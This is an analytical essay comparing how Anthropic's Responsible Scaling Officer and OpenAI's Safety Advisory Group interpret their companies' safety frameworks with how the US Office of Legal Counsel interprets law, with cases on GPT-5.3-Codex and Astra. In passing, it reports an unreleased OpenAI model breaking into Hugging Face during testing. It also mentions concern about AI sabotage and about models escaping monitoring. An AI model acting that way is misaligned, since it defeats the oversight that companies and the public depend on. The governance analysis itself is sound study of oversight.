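# Who interprets the rules: safety bodies at AI companies compared with the Office of Legal Counsel

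## The bodies compared and the rules they read

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) is a small office in the US Department of Justice that tells the President and the executive agencies what the law means. Senior officials can ask it whether a statute lets them do something. If the question matters enough, OLC gives them a written opinion on what the law requires or allows, and they act on it. AI companies have recently created roles that look similar. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who rules on what the company's safety policy means. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members judge whether a new model is capable enough to trigger the stricter parts of the company's rules.

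In each case, a person or body inside an organisation says what a rule binding that organisation means, and the organisation follows that interpretation. Such a person or body is an interpreting authority. Courts interpret rules too, but they seldom hear these questions. To sue over a government programme, a plaintiff generally has to know that it exists and show that it harmed them personally, and secrecy makes both hard. A company safety policy is even less likely to reach court. Anthropic describes its own as voluntary, and an outsider who thinks the company has misread it will usually have no legal claim.

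OLC is useful for comparison mostly because it has a history, including the secret opinions that supported warrantless surveillance after 2001. The safety positions at AI companies date from 2023 at the earliest and have left little record so far. Law professors have written a great deal about OLC, and AI governance researchers have written about the company policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, for example, is an outside account of how Anthropic's policy works and how it has changed. Searches found no published work that compares the company positions with OLC.

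### The Office of Legal Counsel and FISA

The power OLC exercises formally belongs to the Attorney General. The Judiciary Act of 1789 created that post to argue the government's cases in the Supreme Court and to give legal advice when the President required it or a department head requested it. The Department of Justice was not created until 1870, so for eighty years the Attorney General largely handled requests for advice himself, by letter.

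The modern provisions are in title 28 of the United States Code. Section 511 requires the Attorney General to advise the President on questions of law, section 512 lets the head of an executive department require an opinion on a legal question that arises in running the department, and section 513 covers questions from the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Section 510 allows the Attorney General to delegate any function of the office to another officer or unit of the Justice Department, and a department regulation delegates the opinion work to OLC. Because this authority is delegated, an Attorney General who dislikes an OLC answer can take the question back.

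OLC is headed by an Assistant Attorney General, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, though acting heads have run the office for long stretches. The job is prestigious, and William Rehnquist and Antonin Scalia both held it before they reached the Supreme Court. The office is very small, with about two dozen lawyers for an executive branch of some two million civilian employees.

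Most requests for OLC opinions come from the White House Counsel and the general counsels of departments and agencies. A 1979 executive order also directs agencies whose heads serve at the President's pleasure to bring their legal disputes with one another to the Attorney General. OLC handles those disputes too. Members of Congress, judges and private citizens cannot request an opinion. Agencies mostly ask before they act, so a typical question concerns something the government would like to do.

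The OLC story centres on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 1978 after a Senate committee under Frank Church had documented decades of spying on Americans by their own intelligence agencies. FISA requires a court order for much of the government's electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence, and it set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to grant or refuse those orders. The Chief Justice picks the judges from the federal district courts, seven at first and eleven since 2001. A single judge considers the government's application in secret, ordinarily with no lawyer on the other side, and has to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. A three-judge court of review hears the government's appeals. Congress also made it a crime for officials to conduct electronic surveillance without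 statutory authority, and declared FISA and the ordinary wiretap laws the exclusive means of conducting it. The court limits internal interpretation less than might be expected, because it rules only on the applications that the government files. If lawyers inside the executive branch conclude that a programme needs no order, the government files no application, which is how the surveillance programme of October 2001 could begin on legal advice alone.

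### Safety frameworks and thresholds

The company bodies read a different kind of text, the safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. Its operative provisions are thresholds, levels of capability at which the company is to add safeguards or review. A determination is the company's formal finding that a model has or has not reached a threshold.

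One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, concerns existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic ties a package of safeguards, called ASL-3 protections, to this threshold. They include classifiers (separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers), controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security controls.

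Somebody has to decide what "significantly" means in that definition. If a model saves a biology student a week in the library, test scores can help show whether that help is significant, but they don't settle it. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

The strength of Anthropic's commitments has also changed. In the first version, of September 2023, the company defined capability levels with required mitigations and, according to GovAI, committed to pausing if it could not put adequate mitigations in place in time. The third version, of February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it declines to bind itself to unilaterally. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections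 or better. The more ambitious industry-wide standard is that a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. An RSO interpreting this policy may therefore first have to work out whether a passage is a promise or a recommendation. OLC has some experience of vague texts, including the Constitution, but a statute that forbids wiretapping without an order is clearly a requirement.

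OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at this level needs adequate safeguards before release. Critical capability opens a qualitatively new route to severe harm and requires safeguards during development as well. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity, for example, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls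 that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI has since had to apply this threshold. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI determined on 1 September that it was, and *Path to Astra* presents the model as the first the company has designated Critical and describes stronger safeguards for its release. The 2025 text leaves OpenAI to decide how many systems count as "many" and how complete a set of safeguards must be before the company has "specified" it and the halt can end.

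OpenAI wrote in its framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 18 August, two weeks before the Astra determination, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to the Astra evidence and to an episode during testing in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No newer version of the framework seems to have appeared before the determination, so OpenAI probably judged its first Critical model under the version it had just said was out of date.

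California and the European Union now have rules on frontier AI developers' safety practices, but both companies respond to those rules partly in separate documents. Anthropic says in the RSP that where a statute such as California's SB 53 has its own definition of catastrophic risk, it addresses the statutory requirement in a separate compliance framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match the California and EU rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. A regulator with a complaint would probably start from the compliance document and might never consider how the RSO or the SAG reads the main policy.

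### The company bodies

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the designated Anthropic staff member responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic has committed to having one since the first version of the policy. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026 and apparently still current, lists six duties for the post. The last, in full, is "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". This clause is the closest thing in either company's framework to the Attorney General's opinion power, and it is about as brief as the 1789 text that created that power.

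The RSO's other five duties are to propose changes to the policy, approve model development and deployment decisions, check major contracts against the policy, oversee its implementation (including whether it gets enough resources), and receive reports that someone has broken it. The RSO therefore helps to run the policy as well as interpreting it, whereas OLC lawyers do not run the programmes they advise on. The RSO also shares with the chief executive the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough.

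Anthropic (2026) has published at least one example of a question about how to read its rules, in an October 2024 review, kept on its page of policy updates, of how well it had followed the first version of the RSP. That version named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. Staff had replaced them with tasks they thought better, although one could read the policy as requiring a formal amendment first. Anthropic listed this among a few instances in which it had fallen short of the full letter of the policy, judged the risk minimal, and removed the ambiguity in the next version. It did not name who had decided that the tests could go ahead. Although the stakes were low, the case is typical in that the text allowed two readings, people inside the company acted on the more convenient one, and outsiders learned of it afterwards because the company chose to tell them.

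Anthropic's board of directors, which is above the RSO, approves changes to the RSP and receives each Risk Report, the company's periodic published account of its models' risks and its reasons for going ahead. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can appoint a majority of the directors. Under the RSP, the board consults the LTBT on changes to the policy, and since April 2026 the LTBT has been able to call for an external review of a Risk Report, in which an outside organisation with access to non-public material assesses the report.

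OpenAI's nearest counterpart to the RSO is a group, the SAG. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's post on the current framework, describes it as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The SAG reviews the test results for each covered model, determines whether the model has crossed a threshold, and recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. OpenAI gives the SAG no interpretive power as general as the RSO's, but the group does make the final determination when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. That power is considerable because a model outside the framework needs no determination under it.

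The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of directors, oversees these decisions and can demand reports on them. In the 2025 framework, review by the SAG is a fixed step before a covered deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) instead says that the company's determinations at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, which is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The "may" could be loose drafting in a blog post, or it could reflect the post's wider range of decisions, many of them about training and internal use. It could also mean that the SAG now sees only some of the determinations.

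## Interpreting a rule, changing it, waiving it and finding the facts

A company can go ahead with something its safety framework seems to forbid by interpreting the rule to allow it, changing the rule, waiving it for the occasion, or finding that the facts that would trigger it are absent. Outsiders easily mistake one of these for another because any of them can lead to the same release. The comparison with OLC is about interpretation.

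In the earlier example of Anthropic's weapons threshold, a model might save a biology student a week in the library. The company interprets the rule if it decides that saving a week is not significant help. It changes the rule if it replaces "significantly" with "decisively". It waives the rule if it accepts that the help is significant but makes a one-time exception and releases the model without the ASL-3 protections. It finds facts if it tests the model and concludes that the student would not save a week.

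Three questions help tell these acts apart: does the text change, who has the power to decide, and who must be told? The answers below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's 2025 framework.

| Act | Does the text change? | Who has the power? | Who has to hear about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting | No | Anthropic: the RSO. OpenAI: the SAG, on whether the framework covers a model; nobody named for other questions | No specific duty to tell anyone |
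| Changing | Yes | Anthropic: the board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the RSO, in consultation with the LTBT. OpenAI: the company's leadership, on the SAG's recommendation | Anthropic: the public, by the day the change takes effect. OpenAI: no notice rule in the framework |
| Waiving | No | Anthropic: nobody named, but the company may depart from practices it has described in a Risk Report. OpenAI: nobody named, but the company may lower its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable ones | Anthropic: usually readers of a later Risk Report, if the departure is noteworthy. OpenAI: the public |
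| Finding facts | No | Anthropic: the chief executive and the RSO. OpenAI: the SAG, with final decisions left to leadership | Mostly the public, through Risk Reports and the safety reports that accompany major releases |

To use its waiver, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and still protect its models better than the rival does. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, under which the company would also have pressed the US government for regulation. Both companies promised to disclose a decision to lower their safeguards because of a competitor, but neither made a comparable promise about interpreting a rule in a way that has the same effect.

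Interpretation and fact-finding are the hardest pair to separate. Asking whether a better experiment could settle the disagreement helps to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before from internal tests and expert assessments. It was a finding of fact because further tests could have changed it.

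Other disputes involve both fact and interpretation. In July 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Fortune (2026) that one of OpenAI's rogue models, then in the news, seemed to him to have met the Critical definition for cybersecurity. Part of that definition covers a model that can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Server logs could show what the model did, but someone would still have to decide how well defended a target must be to count as "hardened" and how much of an attack must be new for the strategy to be "novel".

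### Anthropic's replaced tests, 2024

Anthropic's staff replaced the placeholder autonomy tests, but the text of the policy did not change until version 2.0, so the replacement looks like an interpretation.

Whether staff had the power to replace the named tests is a harder question. If the policy already let them choose better tests, they were interpreting it and needed nobody's permission. If the named tests were part of the rule, replacing them amended the rule, which staff had no authority to do. Calling the decision an interpretation therefore assumes that the first reading is right.

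Unlike the staff's reading, the stricter one would have required the board to approve each improvement to a test in advance. Anthropic explained in the changelog for version 2.0 that its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. The company also believed that the new tests better measured the ability the policy was concerned with, which was doing tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. That is a respectable defence of the substitution, but it doesn't establish that the policy permitted it.

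Other lapses in Anthropic's October 2024 review look different. The company finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval had run out, explaining that the delay let its teams improve the tests. It called the definition of the interval ambiguous, but the delay looks more like a small waiver than an interpretation of "three months". In another domain, the tests were not designed to establish a safety margin the policy required, because existing techniques could not measure it with confidence. Staff relied instead on observation and rough predictions.

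Anthropic then rewrote the rules on all three points. It lengthened the interval to six months, replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates, and stopped prescribing particular tests. In each case, the company's practice had departed from the text, or at least from one reading of it, and the company later changed the text to match.

### Anthropic's insiders, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic openly narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, the part of the ASL-3 protections meant to stop people stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). Until then, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a foreign state. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

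A footnote defines a sophisticated insider broadly, as anyone who has persistent access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard thus excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights, though it still covered employees with no such access.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which the company thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. For the threshold on automated AI research, the company worried mainly about sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which does not generally require anyone to steal weights. The argument about the small number of employees is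 open to question, because one employee could give any number of people access by posting the weights online.

Still, this was plainly an amendment. The wording changed, and the policy allowed only the board, in consultation with the LTBT, to make such changes and required that they be published before taking effect. Anthropic also posted a notice on its updates page, calling the revision minor. Because the text itself changed, nobody at the company had to argue that "internal employees", whom the standard listed among the threats, had never included engineers with access to the weights.

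The timing still looks suspicious. Version 2.2 placed all of Anthropic's models under the lower ASL-2 standard, so the company loosened the ASL-3 requirement before any model had to meet it. The company may have noticed that the rule was badly drafted as it was about to apply, or it may have doubted that it could comply. The published reasons fit either explanation, but because the change was public, outsiders could at least read and dispute them.

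### OpenAI's coding model, February 2026

OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, is the closest of the three cases to the work of a legal office. This was the company's first launch of a model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under the table of thresholds in OpenAI's framework, a model with High cyber capability requires safeguards against misalignment, which means acting on aims its developers did not intend. The requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment", meaning extensive use by OpenAI's own staff.

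Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. OpenAI answered with an interpretation and a finding of fact. It interpreted the safeguards as necessary only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and it found that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

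OpenAI had set out the interpretation in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model with High cyber capability needed the safeguards for internal use. It had intended the safeguards to apply when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

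The quoted words come from the column of the framework's table that describes the risks of High cyber capability. There OpenAI warned that a model that also had long-range autonomy might get past the company's monitoring and compromise its ability to track every other risk. The next column lists the required safeguards, and its line on misalignment has no condition about autonomy. OpenAI in effect took the condition from the description of the risk and added it to the requirement.

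There is a decent case for doing so. Under the framework, staff work out how a risk could arise before choosing safeguards, and the only misalignment risk in the cybersecurity row depends on autonomy. A separate table also gives some support. Its entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report on any model with High capability in any tracked area. Taken literally, that would cover every model OpenAI already treated as High in biology, autonomous or not, so the company may well have meant the entry only for autonomous models.

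The case against the February reading is probably stronger. The framework already allowed OpenAI to argue that its misalignment safeguards were sufficient because a model was incapable of causing severe harm on its own, and to support that argument with evaluations of long-range autonomy. Under that framework, OpenAI has to demonstrate weak autonomy in a report to the SAG, but the February reading makes weak autonomy a reason for not needing the report. Calvin wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

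On the watchdog's reading, OpenAI would probably have broken its own rule, because it would have struggled to produce the demonstration. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line. It was monitoring the model's internal use only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a report on internal deployment risks.

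OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two findings. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule that out. It had no definitive evidence on autonomy either, but there it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to go ahead. Nolan reported that the Midas Project challenged this weak point, arguing that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the necessary autonomy because a less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

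The note was formally an interpretation because it did not change the text. OpenAI promised to make the text's meaning more explicit in a future version, which it was still preparing in August. In the meantime, the note had much the same effect as an amendment. It is unclear who had the power to issue it. The SAG has the final say on whether the framework covers a model, but everyone agreed that it covered this one. OpenAI's spokesperson credited the SAG with helping to confirm the finding on autonomy but did not say who had made the interpretation. The public learned of the interpretation only with the release, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule beforehand.

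### Why strain a rule that one can rewrite?

The two companies wrote the rules they interpret, and this is the basis of a serious objection to comparing them with OLC. It runs as follows:

1. OLC cannot amend the statutes it interprets.
2. A company can amend its own safety framework.
3. An organisation that can amend a rule has no need to strain its meaning, least of all in secret.

If all three are true, OLC's worst episodes had a cause that doesn't exist at AI companies, so they are a poor guide to what the RSO or the SAG will do.

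The first premise is correct. Only Congress can amend FISA. In 2001, the White House wanted surveillance without court orders. It could have asked Congress for a new law, which would have meant public debate, but it relied instead on a legal reading under which the orders were unnecessary.

The second premise is truer of the company as a whole than of the person who interprets the policy. Anthropic's RSO can propose an amendment but cannot adopt one. If a model is due for release on Thursday and the policy seems to block it, the RSO can try to get a change through the board, with the LTBT consulted, or can make a judgment call alone. A board is much easier to persuade than Congress, but it is still a separate body and may refuse. At OpenAI the premise is closer to fully true, because the same leadership makes the final decisions on both releases and changes to the framework.

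Amendment is also limited because it mainly helps with future cases. OpenAI was already using GPT-5.3-Codex internally when it published its note on the model. A new version of the framework in February could have set clear terms for later deployments, but it would not have shown that the existing deployment had complied. A statement of what the rule had meant all along could show that.

Some evidence supports the third premise. Anthropic amended its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. Five of those changes came in 2026, including repeated rewrites of its threshold for AI-accelerated research. After version 3.0 came out, readers pointed to unclear wording in two places, and Anthropic revised the text within six weeks. The change on insiders fits the same pattern. A company that amends its policy this readily has less reason to rely on doubtful interpretations of it.

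Even so, the premise is too strong. In 2024 Anthropic's staff could have asked for an amendment before replacing the tests, and in 2026 OpenAI could have revised its framework before releasing the model, but neither did. An amendment takes time, needs other people's agreement, and lets critics compare the old and new versions of the rule. OpenAI would have had to explain why it was adding a condition to a safety requirement in the week when a model was about to trigger it. OLC's clients could not amend the statute, but a company that can amend its rule can still prefer to reinterpret it merely because that is quicker and less embarrassing.

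The known cases do not show how often companies interpret their rules in secret, because they include only interpretations that became public. Both companies disclosed the ones described above. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which may reveal some undisclosed interpretations, as may Anthropic's Risk Reports. However, neither company commits to announcing when it adopts a new interpretation.

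Anthropic once came close to doing so. Under version 2.2, where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive and "aim to clarify the ambiguity in the next policy update". This was a weak promise, but it meant that each interpretation could lead to a clarification in the public text. Version 3.4 keeps the RSO's power to interpret the policy but omits the promise.

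The objection is therefore a reason to expect fewer desperate readings at AI companies than at OLC, especially on large questions that a board has time to consider. It is a much weaker reason in the days just before a release. It is also an awkward defence of the companies. If a company doesn't need to strain its rules because it can rewrite them, the rules protect the public less than a statute would, however honestly the company interprets them.

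### What California's SB 53 adds

California now somewhat restricts how major AI developers can rewrite their safety rules. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it prohibits misleading statements about compliance. A violation can cost a company millions of dollars, depending on how serious it is and how long it lasts. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change, but it still chooses most of the content. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that under the law a company basically has to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it, and can change it as needed.

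The law could make interpretation more attractive. Departing from the framework now risks a fine, and changing it requires a public justification. A company that keeps the words but adopts a narrower reading can claim it has done neither. The change rule probably does little to prevent this, because a new reading of old words may not count as a modification.

The ban on misleading statements may be the better check. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. For GPT-5.3-Codex, that confidence depended at least partly on its reading of the cybersecurity row. If a company bases a claim of compliance on an implausible reading, a prosecutor could argue that the claim itself is misleading. The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

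## When an internal reading binds, and whom it protects

Lawyers describe OLC opinions as binding, but the word covers three different things. An interpretation can bind downward, so that staff have to follow it even if they think it is wrong. It can bind upward, so that the people in charge cannot simply ignore it. It can also protect people who relied on it if someone later decides it was mistaken. An organisation can have any one of these without the others. For example, a junior engineer might have to obey a ruling that the chief executive is free to disregard and that is no defence in court.

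### Who has to follow OLC

OLC's authority over the agencies comes mostly from custom. When Congress created the Attorney General's advisory role in 1789, it did not require anyone to follow the advice. In 1854, Attorney General Caleb Cushing observed that officials generally followed the opinions anyway, partly because going against one would seem like defying the law, and partly because the government could hardly function without uniform rules.

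Randolph Moss, who headed OLC at the end of the Clinton administration, defended the modern practice in *Executive Branch Legal Interpretation* (2000). He argued that agencies bring a question to OLC largely because everyone will treat the answer as settling it. He concluded that if OLC's answer ends the argument and no court is likely to hear the question, the office should give its best view of the law rather than the best available argument for what the client wants to do.

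In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, that put in writing the duty of all executive branch employees to follow the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General in their official work. Under the order, no employee may present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States without the President's authorisation or the Attorney General's written permission. The order also covers independent regulatory commissions, which OLC had traditionally asked to agree to follow an opinion before it would issue one.

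The order probably changed little for a lawyer at an ordinary department. It matters more if the President and OLC disagree, because the President's own reading is now expressly controlling too. The order tightened the duty on subordinate officials but gave OLC no new power over the President.

### Libya and the President's freedom to disagree

The President can reject OLC's advice, as Moss accepted, but Presidents rarely do so in public. The best-known modern case concerns the 2011 air campaign in Libya and the 1973 War Powers Resolution. After a President reports that US forces have entered hostilities, the Resolution generally gives him sixty days to obtain authorisation from Congress or end their involvement. President Obama reported the Libya operation on 21 March, so the period ran out on 20 May. Congress had not authorised the campaign by then, and American aircraft and drones were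 still taking part in it.

Whether the President was breaking the law depended on the meaning of "hostilities", which the statute does not define. Charlie Savage reported in the *New York Times* that June that Caroline Krass, OLC's acting head, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, thought the American role still amounted to hostilities. Robert Bauer, the White House Counsel, and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, thought it did not. They argued that the mission was too limited to count, since it involved no ground troops, had caused no American deaths and was unlikely to escalate. Obama sided with Bauer and Koh, and the operation continued until the end of October.

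Normally, OLC would have gathered the other legal offices' views and then issued its own conclusion, which Obama would have had to overrule. This time the White House collected the views itself and treated OLC's as one among several, and there was no formal opinion on the question. Trevor Morrison, a law professor who had worked in both OLC and the White House Counsel's office, criticised this departure from the usual process in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*.

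Ten members of the House of Representatives sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case for lack of standing. The administration was still embarrassed, because the disagreement leaked and Koh had to defend its definition before a Senate committee. OLC's advice therefore binds a President only weakly, through the political damage of being seen to go against it, and that damage mostly disappears if nobody outside finds out.

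### Protection for officials who relied on an opinion

OLC's advice is much stronger as protection. In August 2002 the office told the CIA that certain interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, would not violate the federal law against torture. OLC later withdrew much of the legal reasoning, but by then interrogators had used the techniques on prisoners. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office in 2003, wrote in his memoir *The Terror Presidency* (2007) that such an opinion is in effect an advance pardon.

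The protection came partly from prosecutors, because an opinion is not legally a pardon. When the Obama administration published the interrogation opinions in 2009, Attorney General Eric Holder said that the Justice Department would not prosecute people who had acted in good faith and within its legal advice. John Durham, a federal prosecutor, reviewed the treatment of 101 detainees to see whether interrogators had gone beyond that advice, and he opened full criminal investigations into two deaths. Holder announced in 2012 that both had closed without charges.

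Congress had also given interrogators a defence in the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005. It applies if they did not know that a practice was unlawful and a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would not have known either. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice is an important factor.

The Constitution also offers some protection, because courts have held that the government cannot fairly convict people for conduct that its responsible officials told them was legal. In 1976 a federal appeals court went further and overturned the convictions of two men who had burgled the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist for a secret White House unit. It ruled that the trial judge should have let the jury consider whether the men reasonably relied on the White House operative who recruited them.

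The *Washington Post* reported in November 2025 that OLC had written a classified opinion supporting military strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs, and that the opinion said personnel who took part would not be exposed to future prosecution. OLC cannot guarantee that, since a later Attorney General could reject the whole analysis. Under military law, following an order is also no defence if a person of ordinary sense would know the order was unlawful. Even so, a prosecutor would have to explain why a pilot should have known the strikes were unlawful when the Justice Department had concluded they were lawful.

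In all these cases the adviser and the prosecutor belong to the same government, usually the same department, which is why OLC's advice is so valuable to the people who act on it. A company has no equivalent arrangement.

### How a decision moves through each company

Anthropic's chief executive and RSO share the final decision on a risk assessment. If both must agree, the RSO has a kind of veto, which OLC does not have over the President.

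The RSO's power over interpretation is less clear. Version 3.4 of the policy no longer names the chief executive as an alternative interpreter, but none of the RSO's listed duties covers a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive. For example, the RSO might think that saving a biology student a week of work is "significant" help with a weapon, and the chief executive might disagree. Even after losing that argument, the RSO might still refuse to accept the risk assessment, which would have much the same effect as winning it.

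When Anthropic's case for a release rests largely on the claim that competitors' models already create the same danger, and that its own model therefore adds little, the board and the LTBT must also approve the decision. The extra approval is justified because this argument gets easier to make as the rest of the industry gets more careless, and every company can make it about the others. For other decisions, the directors can still overrule management, as any board can, while the LTBT has influence mainly through choosing directors.

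OpenAI's process has more steps. Staff run automated tests on a model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG. If the SAG is unsure whether the model has crossed a threshold, it can ask for deeper research. Staff also describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or concludes that the safeguards are inadequate and proposes better ones or a more limited release. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to accept any remaining risk and release the model.

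OpenAI said explicitly that the SAG's advice does not bind leadership. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, and the group has no ability to "filibuster". To bypass the SAG, OpenAI's chief executive would only have to use a clause in the framework, whereas Obama had to depart from an established custom to avoid a formal OLC opinion.

The SAG does have some authority of its own. It rules on whether the framework covers a model, and it approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and form the basis for the thresholds. It is less clear whether its findings on the thresholds bind leadership. The SAG "determines" that a model has crossed a threshold, but leadership makes "all final decisions". The chief executive may be able to declare that a model is below Critical after the SAG has found the opposite, or may have to accept the finding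 and decide only what to do about it. This matters because a Critical finding is supposed to halt development.

The SSC can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them or order a different course. But a release does not have to wait for the directors, so they have to notice a problem and step in. By contrast, Anthropic's rule on comparisons with competitors requires approval from both the board and the LTBT before the company can proceed.

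OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document published in May 2026, does little to change this. In it, the company promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the SAG and external experts "as available and appropriate". It is unclear whether this phrase covers the SAG or only the experts. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee these risks for European purposes. For more on who approves a deployment, OpenAI refers readers back to the 2025 framework, including the clause that lets leadership act without the SAG.

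Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, relies more on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a level of dangerous capability becomes generally available only after an appropriate corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The framework names examples, such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, but does not specify which body decides each case. On paper, these committees have a stronger role than the SAG because they approve rather than recommend. But with several eligible committees, it is harder to know whom to hold responsible, and the company has some choice about where to take a difficult question.

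| Organisation | Who proposes or advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive branch | OLC, at the request of the White House or an agency | The official who asked, who by custom follows OLC | The Attorney General or the President |
| Anthropic, most decisions | Staff who assess the risks | The chief executive and the RSO | The board |
| Anthropic, case resting largely on competitors' risks | The chief executive and the RSO | The board and the LTBT must also approve | The board |
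| OpenAI | The SAG | The chief executive or a designee | The board, with the SSC reviewing |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | An appropriate corporate governance body | Nobody specified; presumably senior management |

### Who decided on Astra?

OpenAI's 2026 decisions on its Astra models are a test of whether outsiders can match these roles to an actual decision. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but the April 2025 version was probably still in force, because the company's announcement of the Critical designation linked to it and searches found no published replacement. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for documenting the safety of training runs as work in progress.

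The evidence for the Critical designation was substantial. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying machine. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. When tested on 20 recently disclosed browser-engine flaws, it discovered and used two others that nobody had reported. OpenAI wrote that "our investigation has led us to conclude" that the model met the threshold.

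The company did not say who reached that conclusion. Its posts of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September use "we" throughout and name no decision-maker. Under the framework, the SAG should have made the finding, and chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designated should have approved the release. That is probably what happened, but it is an inference from the rules. The August conclusion came overnight, but the SAG could still have been involved, because the framework has a fast track for bringing it urgent questions.

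Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, shortly before the Astra tests. This also raises some doubt about who did the underlying work, though OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. The SAG depends on the reports it receives, so a weaker testing team would weaken the SAG even if its formal powers stayed the same.

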